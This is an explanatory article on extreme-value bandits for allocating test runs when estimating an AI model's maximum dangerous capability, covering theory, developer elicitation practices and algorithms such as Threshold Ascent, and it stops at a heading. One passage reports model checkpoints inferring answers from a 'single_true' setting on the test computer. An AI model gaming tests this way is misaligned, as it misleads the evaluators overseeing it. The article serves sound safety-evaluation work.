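# Extreme-value bandits for finding the maximum achievable AI capability

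## What is an extreme bandit, and how does it describe a search for an AI model's best performance?

An extreme bandit is a problem in which someone divides a fixed number of trials among several random sources and counts only the best result. Nobody knows beforehand which source is the most promising, and the only way to learn about a source is to sample it. The problem is also called the max k-armed bandit, where k is the number of sources. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in statistics and machine learning of how to choose among options while still learning about them.

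Developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The extreme bandit is relevant to this work because testers usually want to know the most that a model can do, which may be far above what it does on a typical attempt. A model can do much better or worse depending on its instructions and tools, and its results vary between attempts even with the same set-up. Attempts take time and money, so testers have to decide how to divide them among set-ups.

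### The ordinary bandit

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem* (Streeter and Smith, 2006) describes the classical problem, in which a gambler faces k slot machines and has n plays to collect as much as possible. Each machine pays out at random from its own fixed but unknown distribution. Each machine is an *arm*, each play is a *pull*, and the payout is the *reward*. The gambler must use some pulls to find out which arm pays best (exploration) and wants to use the rest on that arm (exploitation).

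The usual yardstick is regret: the total that the gambler could have expected from the best arm alone, minus the expected total from the pulls actually made. If $\mu^*$ is the highest average reward of any arm and $X_t$ is the reward of pull number $t$, then

$$\text{regret} = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the whole game. An arm's expected total is its average reward multiplied by the number of pulls, so the arm with the highest average is best for any number of pulls. Maximizing the total suits a website that chooses among advertisements, because every click brings in money.

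### Where the extreme bandit came from

*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (Cicirello and Smith, 2005) changed the gambler's goal to maximizing the expected value of the best single reward in the series, regardless of the other rewards.

The motivating problem was scheduling. Many scheduling problems are too hard to solve exactly, so people use heuristics, rules of thumb that quickly produce a decent schedule. A randomised heuristic makes some of its choices by chance, so each restart gives a different schedule. Someone with several such heuristics and time for a thousand restarts has to decide how many restarts to give each one. They will use only the best schedule they find, so a terrible one wastes only the time it took to compute.

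Streeter and Smith studied such a problem in project scheduling, with limited resources and constraints on the time between activities. They ran five randomised rules for choosing the next activity to schedule 10,000 times each on each of 169 hard instances, and treated every instance as a bandit with five arms, one for each rule. An instance counted as hard only if a rule known for its strong performance reached its own best schedule in no more than 1% of its runs. This selection made good results rare, and a rule's average was a poor guide to how good its best schedule would be.

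Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, later wanted to choose among ways of drawing random settings for training a neural network, where only the best trained network matters. The name "extreme bandits" comes from Carpentier and Valko's *Extreme bandits* (2026), which first appeared in 2014. One of their examples is finding the compromised computer in a network by looking for the machine that opens the most outgoing connections at once. They warn that a source with very extreme values often has a low average, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would avoid the source that the searcher needs.

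### A capability test as a bandit

The parts of the problem carry over fairly directly to testing an AI model. An arm is a *configuration*, which is a fixed choice of prompt, tools, settings and scaffold. The scaffold is the software that passes the model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results. A pull is a *run*, one trial of a configuration. The reward is the run's score, such as the number of steps the model completed in a simulated cyberattack. The number of pulls is the *budget*, though real budgets are often set in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) or dollars, and some configurations use more of the budget per run than others.

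Searching for a model's best performance is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the full extent of a capability. The UK's AI Security Institute has called for shared elicitation practices among researchers in AI safety, security and capabilities, to bring out models' full capabilities, "both beneficial and dangerous". A bandit describes the part of elicitation that starts once there is a list of configurations to try. Much of elicitation falls outside this, such as writing a new prompt after reading what went wrong with the old one.

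The configuration around a model can affect how many tasks it solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source agents on 300 software repair tasks. All five used the same model, GPT-4o, which is now old, but differed in their prompts, workflows and tools. Only 52 tasks were solved by all five. The best agent missed 37 tasks that at least one other agent solved, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82 such tasks. Some of this gap may be luck, since a second attempt by the same agent would probably have solved a few tasks that the first missed. Even so, a tester who had tried only one of the five would have underrated the model. The search strategy can matter too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but left out more elaborate strategies such as adaptive branching, so it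 treats its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve.

More runs of the same configuration do not solve this problem. Nishihara and colleagues describe a "rule of 59", under which the best of 59 random samples has at least a 95% chance of being in the top 5% of all possible samples. The rule holds for any distribution, but it covers only the one the samples came from. If a different prompt would have doubled the scores, 59 runs with the first prompt would not reveal this.

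Many capability tests score a run simply as a pass or a fail. Each configuration then has a *success rate* $p$, the probability that one run succeeds, and evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For independent runs,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A success rate of 2% gives a pass@50 of about 64%. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, pass@k is also the expected best score of $k$ runs. The goal of an extreme bandit therefore extends pass@k to include scores between failure and success and runs from different configurations.

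### Extreme regret

To judge a method for dividing up the runs, researchers compare it with an imaginary searcher who knows which one arm is best for the given budget and spends every run on it. This searcher is the *single-arm oracle*. The *extreme regret* of a method is the oracle's expected best result minus the method's own. For $K$ arms and a budget of $n$ runs, the definition that Carpentier and Valko give amounts to

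$$\text{extreme regret} = \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[M_1(n)], \ldots, \mathbb{E}[M_K(n)]\big\} - \mathbb{E}[M(n)].$$

Here $M_k(n)$ is the best score from $n$ runs of configuration $k$ alone, and $M(n)$ is the best score from the $n$ runs that the method chooses, which can mix configurations. The first term is the expected value of $M_k(n)$ for the configuration where that value is highest. The second term is the expected value of $M(n)$.

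In the first term, the extreme bandit takes the maximum over $n$ runs and then the expected value of that maximum, whereas an ordinary bandit takes the expected value of single runs and then looks for the highest. The best arm in an extreme bandit can therefore depend on $n$.

Suppose that configuration A always scores 50. Configuration B scores 90 with probability 0.02 and 20 otherwise, so its average is 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 20 = 21.4. In an ordinary bandit A wins at every budget, by more than two to one. In an extreme bandit the thing to compare is the expected best score. For A it is always 50. For B, the probability that $n$ runs all score 20 is $0.98^n$, and otherwise the best score is 90, which gives

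$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n \text{ runs of B}] = 90 - 70 \times 0.98^n.$$

This passes 50 when $0.98^n$ falls below 4/7, and the first whole number of runs for which it does so is 28.

| Runs | Expected best score of A | Expected best score of B | Probability that B has scored 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 21.4 | 2% |
| 10 | 50 | 32.8 | 18% |
| 27 | 50 | 49.4 | 42% |
| 28 | 50 | 50.2 | 43% |
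| 50 | 50 | 64.5 | 64% |
| 100 | 50 | 80.7 | 87% |

So with a budget of 27 runs, the single-arm oracle uses them all on A, and with 28 it uses them all on B. Even with 28 runs, B is more likely than not to produce only 20s. Its expected best is higher than A's only because 90 is so far above 50.

With 100 runs, the oracle's expected best score is 80.7. A tester who tried each configuration five times, saw that A had the better average and then gave A the other 90 runs would have an expected best score of 53.8, an extreme regret of about 27 points. Splitting the runs equally, with 50 for each configuration, gives an expected best score of 75.4 and a regret of about 5. A tester who ran A once and B 99 times would beat the oracle, with 84.6, because the one run of A guarantees a score of 50 if every run of B scores low. Extreme regret can therefore be negative, and Nishihara and colleagues make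 the same point with a different example. The single-arm oracle is a convenient benchmark, but a better-informed searcher could sometimes beat it.

The best configuration can also depend on the budget when there are more than two to choose from. Nishihara and colleagues, who treat lower values as better, describe an infinite family of arms, one for each number $s$ between 0 and 1. Each arm returns $s$ with probability $s$ and otherwise returns 1, so an arm with a small $s$ rarely gives a good result, but that result is very good. For a budget of $T$ runs, the best $s$ is of order $(\log T)/T$, which shrinks as $T$ grows, so a larger budget makes it worth trying for a rarer result.

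### How the best result grows with more runs

In the example, everything about B is known, but a real tester must estimate from a few runs how much a configuration's best score would improve with many more. That improvement depends on the *tail* of the configuration's score distribution, the part that covers rare, very high results. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies maxima, and a central result for large samples is the extremal types theorem, also called the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem.

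Streeter and Smith compare the extremal types theorem to the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve, more or less regardless of how each one is distributed. The extremal types theorem concerns the largest of many independent results from the same source. This maximum tends to increase with the sample size, so statisticians shift and rescale it to compensate. If its distribution then settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape must be one of three.

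The *Gumbel* distribution is the typical limit for *light-tailed* results, whose tail shrinks exponentially or faster. For example, if men's heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of seven centimetres, the tallest of 100,000 men will on average be only about eight centimetres taller than the tallest of 1,000.

Wealth, by contrast, is *heavy-tailed*. The share of people with more than a given amount falls only as a power of that amount, and a single fortune can dwarf thousands of ordinary ones. The maximum of such results follows the *Fréchet* distribution, and multiplying the number of draws multiplies the expected maximum. The tail index is the exponent of the power law, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2, four times as many draws roughly double the expected maximum. Carpentier and Valko give network traffic as an example of heavy tails.

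The *Weibull* distribution is the limit for certain *bounded* results, which cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. Someone who turns up at random times for a bus that leaves every ten minutes never waits longer than ten minutes. The longest of nine waits will be nine minutes on average, and the longest of 99 will be 9.9 minutes, so the extra trips only bring the longest wait closer to the ten-minute ceiling.

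Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Max K-armed bandit* that when rewards have no ceiling, the best arm for a large enough budget is the one whose maximum grows fastest. A heavy-tailed configuration with a poor average will eventually overtake a light-tailed one with a good average, though this may take more attempts than any tester could run.

The theorem has limits. A percentage score cannot exceed 100. Configuration B in the example fits none of the three shapes, because its best score stays at 20 until it jumps to 90, and no rescaling turns that jump into a smooth curve. The theorem also concerns very large samples. Streeter and Smith found that the generalised extreme value distribution, a single formula that covers all three shapes, often did not fit the results of their scheduling rules even roughly.

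### Use in AI testing so far

As of early December 2026, no published test of a model's dangerous capabilities appears to have used an extreme bandit to divide up its runs. The nearest application is in algorithm discovery, where *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) has language models write and improve heuristics for hard optimisation problems, a use close to the extreme bandit's original one. The arms are four language models of different price and ability, and the method chooses which one to call next. Because the goal is to find the best heuristic in the whole search, the method ranks the models by their estimated highest scores instead of their averages. Across five problems, it matched the best single model and in several cases surpassed all four, and it cost up to 65.6% less than always calling the strongest.

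Those figures are for a method with several other parts, so they do not show how much ranking by high scores contributed. BALLAD also departs from the textbook problem because each model works from heuristics that other models wrote earlier, so the runs are not independent and a model's chances change as the search goes on. To account for this, Verma and colleagues also credit a model when its output helps another model improve later. A capability test would depart from the textbook problem in the same way if testers fed lessons from one run into the prompt for the next.

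In automated machine learning, where software chooses and tunes the learning algorithm, *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) treats the choice as a max k-armed bandit. Its method, MaxUCB, outperformed six earlier extreme bandit algorithms on the paper's benchmarks. *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a token budget among an AI agent's research plans. As in an extreme bandit, the system judges the outcome by the best result of any attempt, but it guides the search by the average result of each branch of plans.

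Most work that applies bandits to language models keeps the ordinary goal. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) selected more than 100 papers for *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, on uses that include choosing prompts, tools and models, and they define the objective of a bandit system as low cumulative regret. In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao also work with a limited evaluation budget, and their arms are combinations of models, prompts and settings, almost the same as in a capability test. But they are looking for a configuration that performs well across a benchmark. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) also ranks combinations of models by their average score. A high average score is the right aim for a company that wants to deploy a dependable product, and in the example above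 it would lead to configuration A.

Safety testers have begun to allocate trials adaptively as well. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) uses a bandit method to decide which test scenarios to run on an AI agent. With 50 trials, equal to 6% of the number of scenarios, it scored 86.1% of what an all-knowing tester could have scored, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation. However, the score is the total of all failures found, weighted by impact, so many moderate failures can outweigh one severe one.

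AI safety research also uses extreme value theory, but without a bandit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of tens of thousands of later ones, where the worst query is the one most likely to draw out a harmful response. The forecasts, which rely on a Gumbel-type tail, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates the probability that the worst of $n$ future queries will exceed a given level of risk. In both papers, the later queries come from a single source, so there is no choice about where to look next.

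## Is the single best result the right measure of a dangerous capability?

The extreme bandit counts only the best result, so it suits a capability test only if testers should care about the best result. The main argument for caring about it is that someone who misuses a model may need only one success. For example, if a criminal asks a model for programs that break into a server and 99 out of 100 fail, the criminal can discard those and use the one that works.

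An average can also obscure a strong configuration among weak ones. Suppose nine configurations never solve a task and a tenth solves it in 40% of runs. The average success rate is 4%, but anyone who finds the tenth configuration, or copies it from someone who did, will succeed 40% of the time.

The maximum is also a more cautious measure than the average. If the best result an attacker could get is harmless, all the others are too, whereas a low average can include an occasional dangerous result. This reasoning only works if the testers' search comes close to the true best result, since a poor search may find nothing dangerous even when a dangerous result is possible.

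### What developers aim for

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach to elicitation, which aims to find the score that reflects what a model can do after an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement includes better prompts, more computation per answer and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They warn that a developer who skips this work may release a model with too few safeguards and learn of its abilities only when someone discovers a new technique. In one case they cite, researchers improved performance on a set of cybersecurity tests by up to 20 times through changes such as letting the model use tools and reason step by step.

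The definition ties the maximum to an attacker's effort, but testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation. A developer could try to exceed the effort any attacker would make, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They leave open how much effort is enough.

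*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, found that seven companies' safety policies cover elicitation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company must evaluate conservatively because others may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than it does, so Google may also judge a model by how much the model speeds up its own work.

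OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all its capability results as a lower bound, because other prompts, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. Some of its scoring already counts only the best attempt. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and receives full credit if it runs code of its choice in any of them. Otherwise, the score pools the intermediate steps from all five attempts, which is more generous than scoring only the best one.

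OpenAI also counts refusals as successes in some biology tests to get a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it cooperated. In a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% expert baseline.

Anthropic uses both the best result and the mean. For the biological tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it ran several versions of the model saved during training, as well as one without safeguards, and reported the highest score of any version as an estimate of the model's ceiling. But some of its thresholds use the mean. In one task, the model had eight attempts at designing RNA sequences, and its mean performance had to exceed that of the best of 57 human participants to pass the higher of two thresholds.

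### Three meanings of "maximum capability"

These practices measure different things, and a tester has to decide which one to search for before choosing a bandit method.

*The best single output* is the highest-scoring output from any run, and an extreme bandit maximizes its score. This output matters most when an attacker can save and reuse it, as with a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw). Its score means little without the number of runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. Almost any text has some tiny probability of appearing, so with unlimited runs even a weak model would eventually produce something dangerous.

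*The highest success rate of any configuration* is $\max_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the success rate of configuration $k$. It measures how reliably the model would succeed for someone who had found the best way to use it. Finding that configuration is a *best-arm identification* problem, in which each configuration is an arm and the tester spends the budget on learning, names one arm as the best, and is judged only on that choice. In one version, the budget is fixed and the tester tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In another, the tester fixes the acceptable chance of error and tries to use as few runs as possible.

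Best-arm identification can require runs that an extreme bandit does not need. If two configurations succeed 30% and 31% of the time, a tester needs about 11,000 runs of each to have a 95% chance of picking the better one. A tester who wants one good output can use either. For this reason, some versions of best-arm identification accept any arm close enough to the best.

*The best result within an attacker's budget* is the expected best score of someone who has $N$ runs and spends them all on the most suitable configuration:

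$$V(N) = \max_k \mathbb{E}[M_k(N)].$$

$V(N)$ is the single-arm oracle's score from the definition of extreme regret, with the attacker's budget in place of the tester's. An extreme bandit fits if the two budgets are about equal. If the attacker can do more runs, the tester has to extrapolate from the tail of the scores. If the attacker can do fewer, the tester's best result will tend to be too high. $V(N)$ assumes that the attacker already knows which configuration to use, and an attacker who has to search for it will usually do worse.

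The two configurations in the earlier example show how much the three quantities can differ. A always scores 50, while B scores 90 in 2% of runs and 20 in the rest. Suppose any score above 80 is dangerous. A tester who runs B 100 times will probably report a best score of 90, even though the highest success rate of either configuration is only 2%. An attacker with ten runs has an 18% chance of getting a dangerous result from B, but would get a higher expected score, 50, from A.

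OpenAI measures something close to the third quantity when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model despite its safety training. The automated attackers adjust their approach based on the model's answers. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attacks only if it withstands all $n$, and OpenAI reports the pass rate for different values of $n$.

### When one success is not enough

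The argument from a single success depends on attackers being able to tell when they have succeeded. This is usually easy in software, because an exploit either gives access to the target or doesn't. In biology, finding out can take weeks of laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether Astra could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. According to OpenAI, one response was the first SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both of its criteria, but its experts doubted the method's efficiency and reliability and could not determine whether it would work in practice. An amateur would find it even harder to pick such a response out of hundreds.

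One useful approach is to count the outputs an attacker can check instead of those the model can generate. At a 2% success rate, 50 outputs will probably include at least one success. But an attacker who can test only three, and can't tell which look promising, will find a success only about 6% of the time.

Failed attempts can also be expensive or alert a defender. Anthropic had models plan and carry out a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would each attach to one protein and ignore a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Claude Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other. Few attackers could afford to repeat such a campaign until it succeeded.

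Detection can be treated in the same spirit. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the attack, perhaps because a defender notices it or the provider closes the account. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

If $d$ is 10%, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt has a 17% chance of succeeding overall, and one with a 20% rate has a 71% chance. Without detection, either attacker would eventually succeed. So where failures are risky, the highest success rate is a better measure of the danger than the best output.

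Attackers can often practise in private. They can install a copy of the software they want to attack, let the model fail against it for days and use only the finished exploit on the real target. A provider also cannot close the account of someone running a stolen or openly released model on their own computers.

A third objection is that one success may be luck. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long cyberattack challenges, and OpenAI reports that the model solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Astra therefore solved 50% more challenges at least once than Sol did, but its average success rate was more than twice as high.

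Luck doesn't matter much if the attacker can keep the result, since an exploit found by luck works as well as any other. It matters more when a plan has many steps. If the model gets each of five steps right 20% of the time, only about one run in 3,000 will work from start to finish. But an attacker who can check each step and try it up to ten times before moving on will complete the plan 57% of the time. The objection is strongest where attackers can't check their progress.

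The maximum also rises with the budget, so a tester who spends more will tend to report a more dangerous model. Results for different models are comparable only if the budgets are similar, and testers should always report the number of runs along with the maximum. The effect of extra runs varies a good deal. SRE-Bench asks models to work out how programs function without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts and Sol 68.7%. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, gives first-attempt figures of 88.0% and 55.9%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have brought it to about 96%. Evidently Sol almost always failed at many of the tasks, and a few more attempts helped little with those.

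An attacker's budget is hard to estimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to the model. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received access on October 26 and delivered their final report on November 13. An attacker could spend months on a released model. But SecureBio could test a version that ordinary users can't get, with the biological safeguards removed.

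In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure *harmful capability uplift* rather than focus on what a model can produce by itself. Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model's best answer may add nothing if the same instructions are easy to find online, and a patient user may get a lot of help from a model whose answers are unremarkable. But measuring uplift requires experiments with people, which are slow. Anthropic skipped them for Claude Opus 5 because it judged another of its models to be more capable. Searching for the best output takes fewer resources and can show which abilities are worth studying with people.

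On balance, the best single output is a good measure when testing for software exploits, because attackers can check exploits in private and reuse them. For laboratory work and live operations, where checks are slow and failures have serious consequences, the highest success rate or the best result from a handful of runs is closer to what an attacker would get.

### False successes

Whatever the threat, a search for the maximum also collects scoring errors. Suppose that a model can't do a task at all, but the automatic grader wrongly records a success in 0.5% of runs. The average success rate would be 0.5%, which is nearly right. The probability of at least one false success in 500 runs is

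$$1 - 0.995^{500} \approx 92\%,$$

so a tester who looks only at the best result will almost certainly conclude that the model can do the task. To bring this risk down to 5%, the grader would have to be wrong no more than about once in 10,000 runs.

Graded scores have the same problem. If 500 runs are all equally good, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. Adaptive allocation can make this worse, because a method that gives more runs to high-scoring configurations will also favour a configuration whose outputs fool the grader.

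Such shortcuts do occur. In a test of protein design, OpenAI didn't tell the model how many of five candidates were correct, but some versions saved during training worked out that only one was, from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". In an ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different flaw from the past and used it to run its own code. The attack worked, but whether it counts as a success depends on whether the tester wants to measure the model's ability to break in or its ability to develop an exploit from a new flaw.

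The remedy is to inspect the winning run and then repeat it. The inspector reads the record of what the model did and checks that the target was realistic. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it had a working attack. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public one. They had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. In a different test, the company used a second AI agent to repair the flaw that an attack was supposed to exploit and see whether the attack still worked. An attack that still works must depend on something else. Inspection is practical because there are few successes to inspect. In the example with 500 runs, the grader would record two or three false successes on average.

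Testers can repeat a result in two ways. They can reuse the same output, for example by running the finished exploit against a fresh copy of the target, to check whether it really works. Or they can rerun the winning configuration from the start to measure how often it succeeds. They should score these new runs separately from the search, because the search picks out configurations that got lucky. If 20 configurations all have a 10% success rate and each gets ten runs, the highest observed success rate will average about 30%.

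Suppose a tester runs the winning configuration 20 more times and asks for at least two further successes. A configuration with a true success rate of 20% will pass 93% of the time. One that can't do the task, with a grader that randomly marks 0.5% of its failures as successes, will pass less than 0.5% of the time. But if the grader makes the same mistake whenever the model uses a certain trick, the new runs will repeat the mistake, and only inspection will catch it. New runs can also miss a rare but real ability, because a configuration that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20. If the original output still works on a fresh target, the tester should count it even when the model can't produce another.

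## How do the algorithms decide which configuration to run next?

After deciding what to search for, a tester still has to choose a configuration before every run. This choice is easiest if the tester already knows the distribution of each configuration's scores. Real testers don't know these distributions, but the solution to the simpler problem shows what a good rule has to take into account.

### If the tester knew every distribution

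Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a searcher called Pandora facing several closed boxes, each holding a reward drawn from a known distribution. Pandora pays a fee to open each box. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman's solution gives each box an index $z$, which he calls its reservation price. If the box has a reward $X$ and a fee $c$, and Pandora learns its contents at once, $z$ is the solution of

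$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)] = c.$$

The left side is the average improvement from opening the box when Pandora already holds a reward of $z$. The index is therefore the held reward at which opening the box is just worth the fee. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest index each time, and stop once her best reward exceeds the index of every closed box.

A tester can treat each new run of a configuration as a new box. In the opening example, configuration A always scores 50, and configuration B scores 90 in 2% of runs and 20 in the rest. If each run deducts $c$ points from the score, A's index is $50 - c$. B's index is the value of $z$ that satisfies $0.02 \times (90 - z) = c$, which is $90 - 50c$ as long as the result is above 20.

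If each run deducts 0.5 points, the indices are 49.5 for A and 65 for B, so the tester should run B until it scores 90. This takes 50 runs on average and deducts 25 points, for a net gain of 65. The net gain equals B's index because, as Weitzman notes, the index is the expected net gain of the best strategy when the supply of identical boxes is unlimited. If each run deducts 1 point, the indices are 49 and 40. The tester should then run A once and stop, because its score of 50 is higher than both indices. The best choice changes from B to A when the deduction reaches about 0.82 points per run.

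The index doesn't depend on how bad the bad results are. If B's failures scored 0 instead of 20, its average would drop from 21.4 to 1.8, but its index would stay the same at either cost. Spreading out the high scores raises the index, so Pandora often starts with a long shot. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies and will use only the better one. Alpha saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega saves 240 with 20% probability and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has the higher average, yet the company should start with omega. That plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

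The reason is that a success with omega makes alpha unnecessary. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a 2023 survey, adds that in its version of the example, a searcher who opens the safe box first will then open the risky one whatever the safe box contains. The searcher therefore learns nothing useful for the next decision by opening the safe box first.

For runs that only pass or fail, the index is $R - c/p$, where $R$ is the reward for a pass, $c$ is the cost of a run, and $p$ is the success rate. If a pass is worth the same in every configuration, the best one to run has the highest success rate per dollar. For example, a configuration that succeeds 2% of the time at $1 a run is better than one that succeeds 10% of the time at $10 a run.

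Weitzman warns that the rule does not easily extend to other problems, and two of his exceptions matter to testers. One is a limit on how many boxes can be opened. Suppose each run costs 0.5 points and the tester can make at most ten. The rule would keep running B until a run succeeded or all ten were used, for an expected best score of 32.8. Using the tenth run on A instead raises this to 56.7 at the same expected cost.

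The other exception is dependence between boxes. If the tester doesn't know B's success rate, each failure is evidence that the next run will fail too. Suppose the tester thinks B's success rate is equally likely to be 4% or zero, which also averages 2%. At 0.5 points a run, someone who knew the rate was 2% would keep running B until it succeeded, but this tester should switch to A after 20 failures. The calculation is easy only because there are two possible rates and nothing to learn about A. With many configurations and no firm prior beliefs, an exact solution is rarely practical, so researchers have developed simpler rules.

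### Favouring the leader

In 2005, Cicirello and Smith proposed a rule that gives most runs to whichever configuration looks best so far. Their analysis makes assumptions that, according to Streeter and Smith, amount to Gumbel-distributed scores. Under those assumptions, the best strategy gives the observed leader a number of runs that grows doubly exponentially relative to the others.

To imitate this, Cicirello and Smith choose each run at random from a Boltzmann distribution, a formula borrowed from physics. If configuration $i$ has a rating $r_i$, its probability of getting the next run is proportional to

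$$e^{r_i/\tau}.$$

$\tau$ is called the temperature. At a high temperature, all configurations have similar chances of being run, and at a low one the leader gets nearly every run. Cicirello and Smith lower the temperature exponentially as the search goes on. If the leader's rating is one unit above a rival's, and the temperature starts at 1 and halves at each stage, the odds of running the leader rather than that rival are about 2.7 to 1, then 7 to 1, 55 to 1 and 3,000 to 1.

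After a few such stages the rival has practically no chance of another run, even if the leader is ahead only because of a lucky start. The user has to choose how quickly the temperature falls, and a good choice depends on the budget and how far apart the ratings are.

### Counting high scores

Streeter and Smith wanted a method that did not depend on a particular shape of distribution. Their algorithm, *Threshold Ascent*, compares configurations by how often they score above a threshold $T$, and raises the threshold as the results improve. The scores must lie between 0 and 1 and be multiples of some fixed step, such as 0.01. Before each run, the algorithm does the following:

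1. It counts all the scores so far that are above $T$. While there are $s$ or more, it raises $T$ by one step.
2. For each configuration, it calculates the share of runs that scored above $T$ and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It runs the configuration with the highest total.

If configuration $i$ has had $n_i$ runs and a share $h_i$ of them scored above $T$, the total is

$$h_i + \frac{L + \sqrt{2 n_i h_i L + L^2}}{n_i}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2nK}{\delta}.$$

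Here $n$ is the budget, $K$ is the number of configurations, and $\delta$ is a small error probability that the user chooses. The bonus comes from a standard bound on how far an observed share can fall below the true share.

The number $s$ controls how selective the threshold is, and useful values lie between 1 and infinity. If $s$ is 1, the threshold moves up to every new best score, so no configuration ever has a score above it. That leaves only the bonus, which is largest for the configuration with the fewest runs, so the runs are split equally among the configurations. If $s$ is infinite, the threshold never moves, and the method is an ordinary bandit that tries to collect as many scores above zero as possible.

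Suppose $s$ is 5 and the configurations are A and B, with their scores divided by 100. The threshold will have reached 0.50 by A's fifth run, and because A never scores above 0.50, none of its later runs can count. After that, only B's scores of 0.90 can distinguish the two configurations. An ordinary bandit would keep rewarding A for its steady scores.

Threshold Ascent works best when the same configuration is the most likely to beat any given threshold above a fairly low level, and when its advantage grows as the threshold rises. A comparison at a moderate threshold, where there is plenty of data, then also holds at high thresholds, where there is little.

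With a small budget, the bonus can outweigh the observed results. For 200 runs, two configurations and a $\delta$ of 0.01, $L$ is about 11.3. Suppose one configuration has scored above the threshold in three of its 20 runs, and the other in none of its 20. Their totals are 1.41 and 1.13, and nearly all of both comes from the bonus. If the better configuration keeps succeeding at the same rate, it gets only about seven more runs before the algorithm switches to the other. A tester with this budget would end up dividing the runs almost equally.

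Achab and colleagues also use a threshold, but they keep it fixed and take into account how high the scores above it are. They replace every score at or below the threshold $u$ with zero, leave the others unchanged, and maximize the total as in an ordinary bandit. They prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, the threshold is high enough and the budget is large, the configuration with the highest average after this change is also the best one for the extreme bandit.

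A threshold of 60 turns all of A's scores into zeros and leaves B with an average of 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, so B wins. With a threshold of 40, A's average stays at 50 and A wins easily. The threshold has to depend on the budget, because A is the better choice for 27 runs or fewer.

Achab and colleagues solve the resulting problem with Robust UCB, an existing algorithm for heavy-tailed rewards. UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms compute an optimistic estimate of each arm's value and always choose the arm with the highest estimate. An ordinary average is unreliable with heavy tails because one enormous score can dominate it, so Robust UCB leaves out scores above a cut-off, which rises as an arm gets more runs. Besides $u$, the user must supply two constants, $\epsilon$ and $v$, that limit how heavy the tails can be. The proof requires a value of $u$ that depends on properties of the tails the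 user doesn't know. Achab and colleagues mention the common practice of estimating the tail index with different thresholds and choosing the lowest threshold at which the estimate is stable.

### Forecasting the maximum

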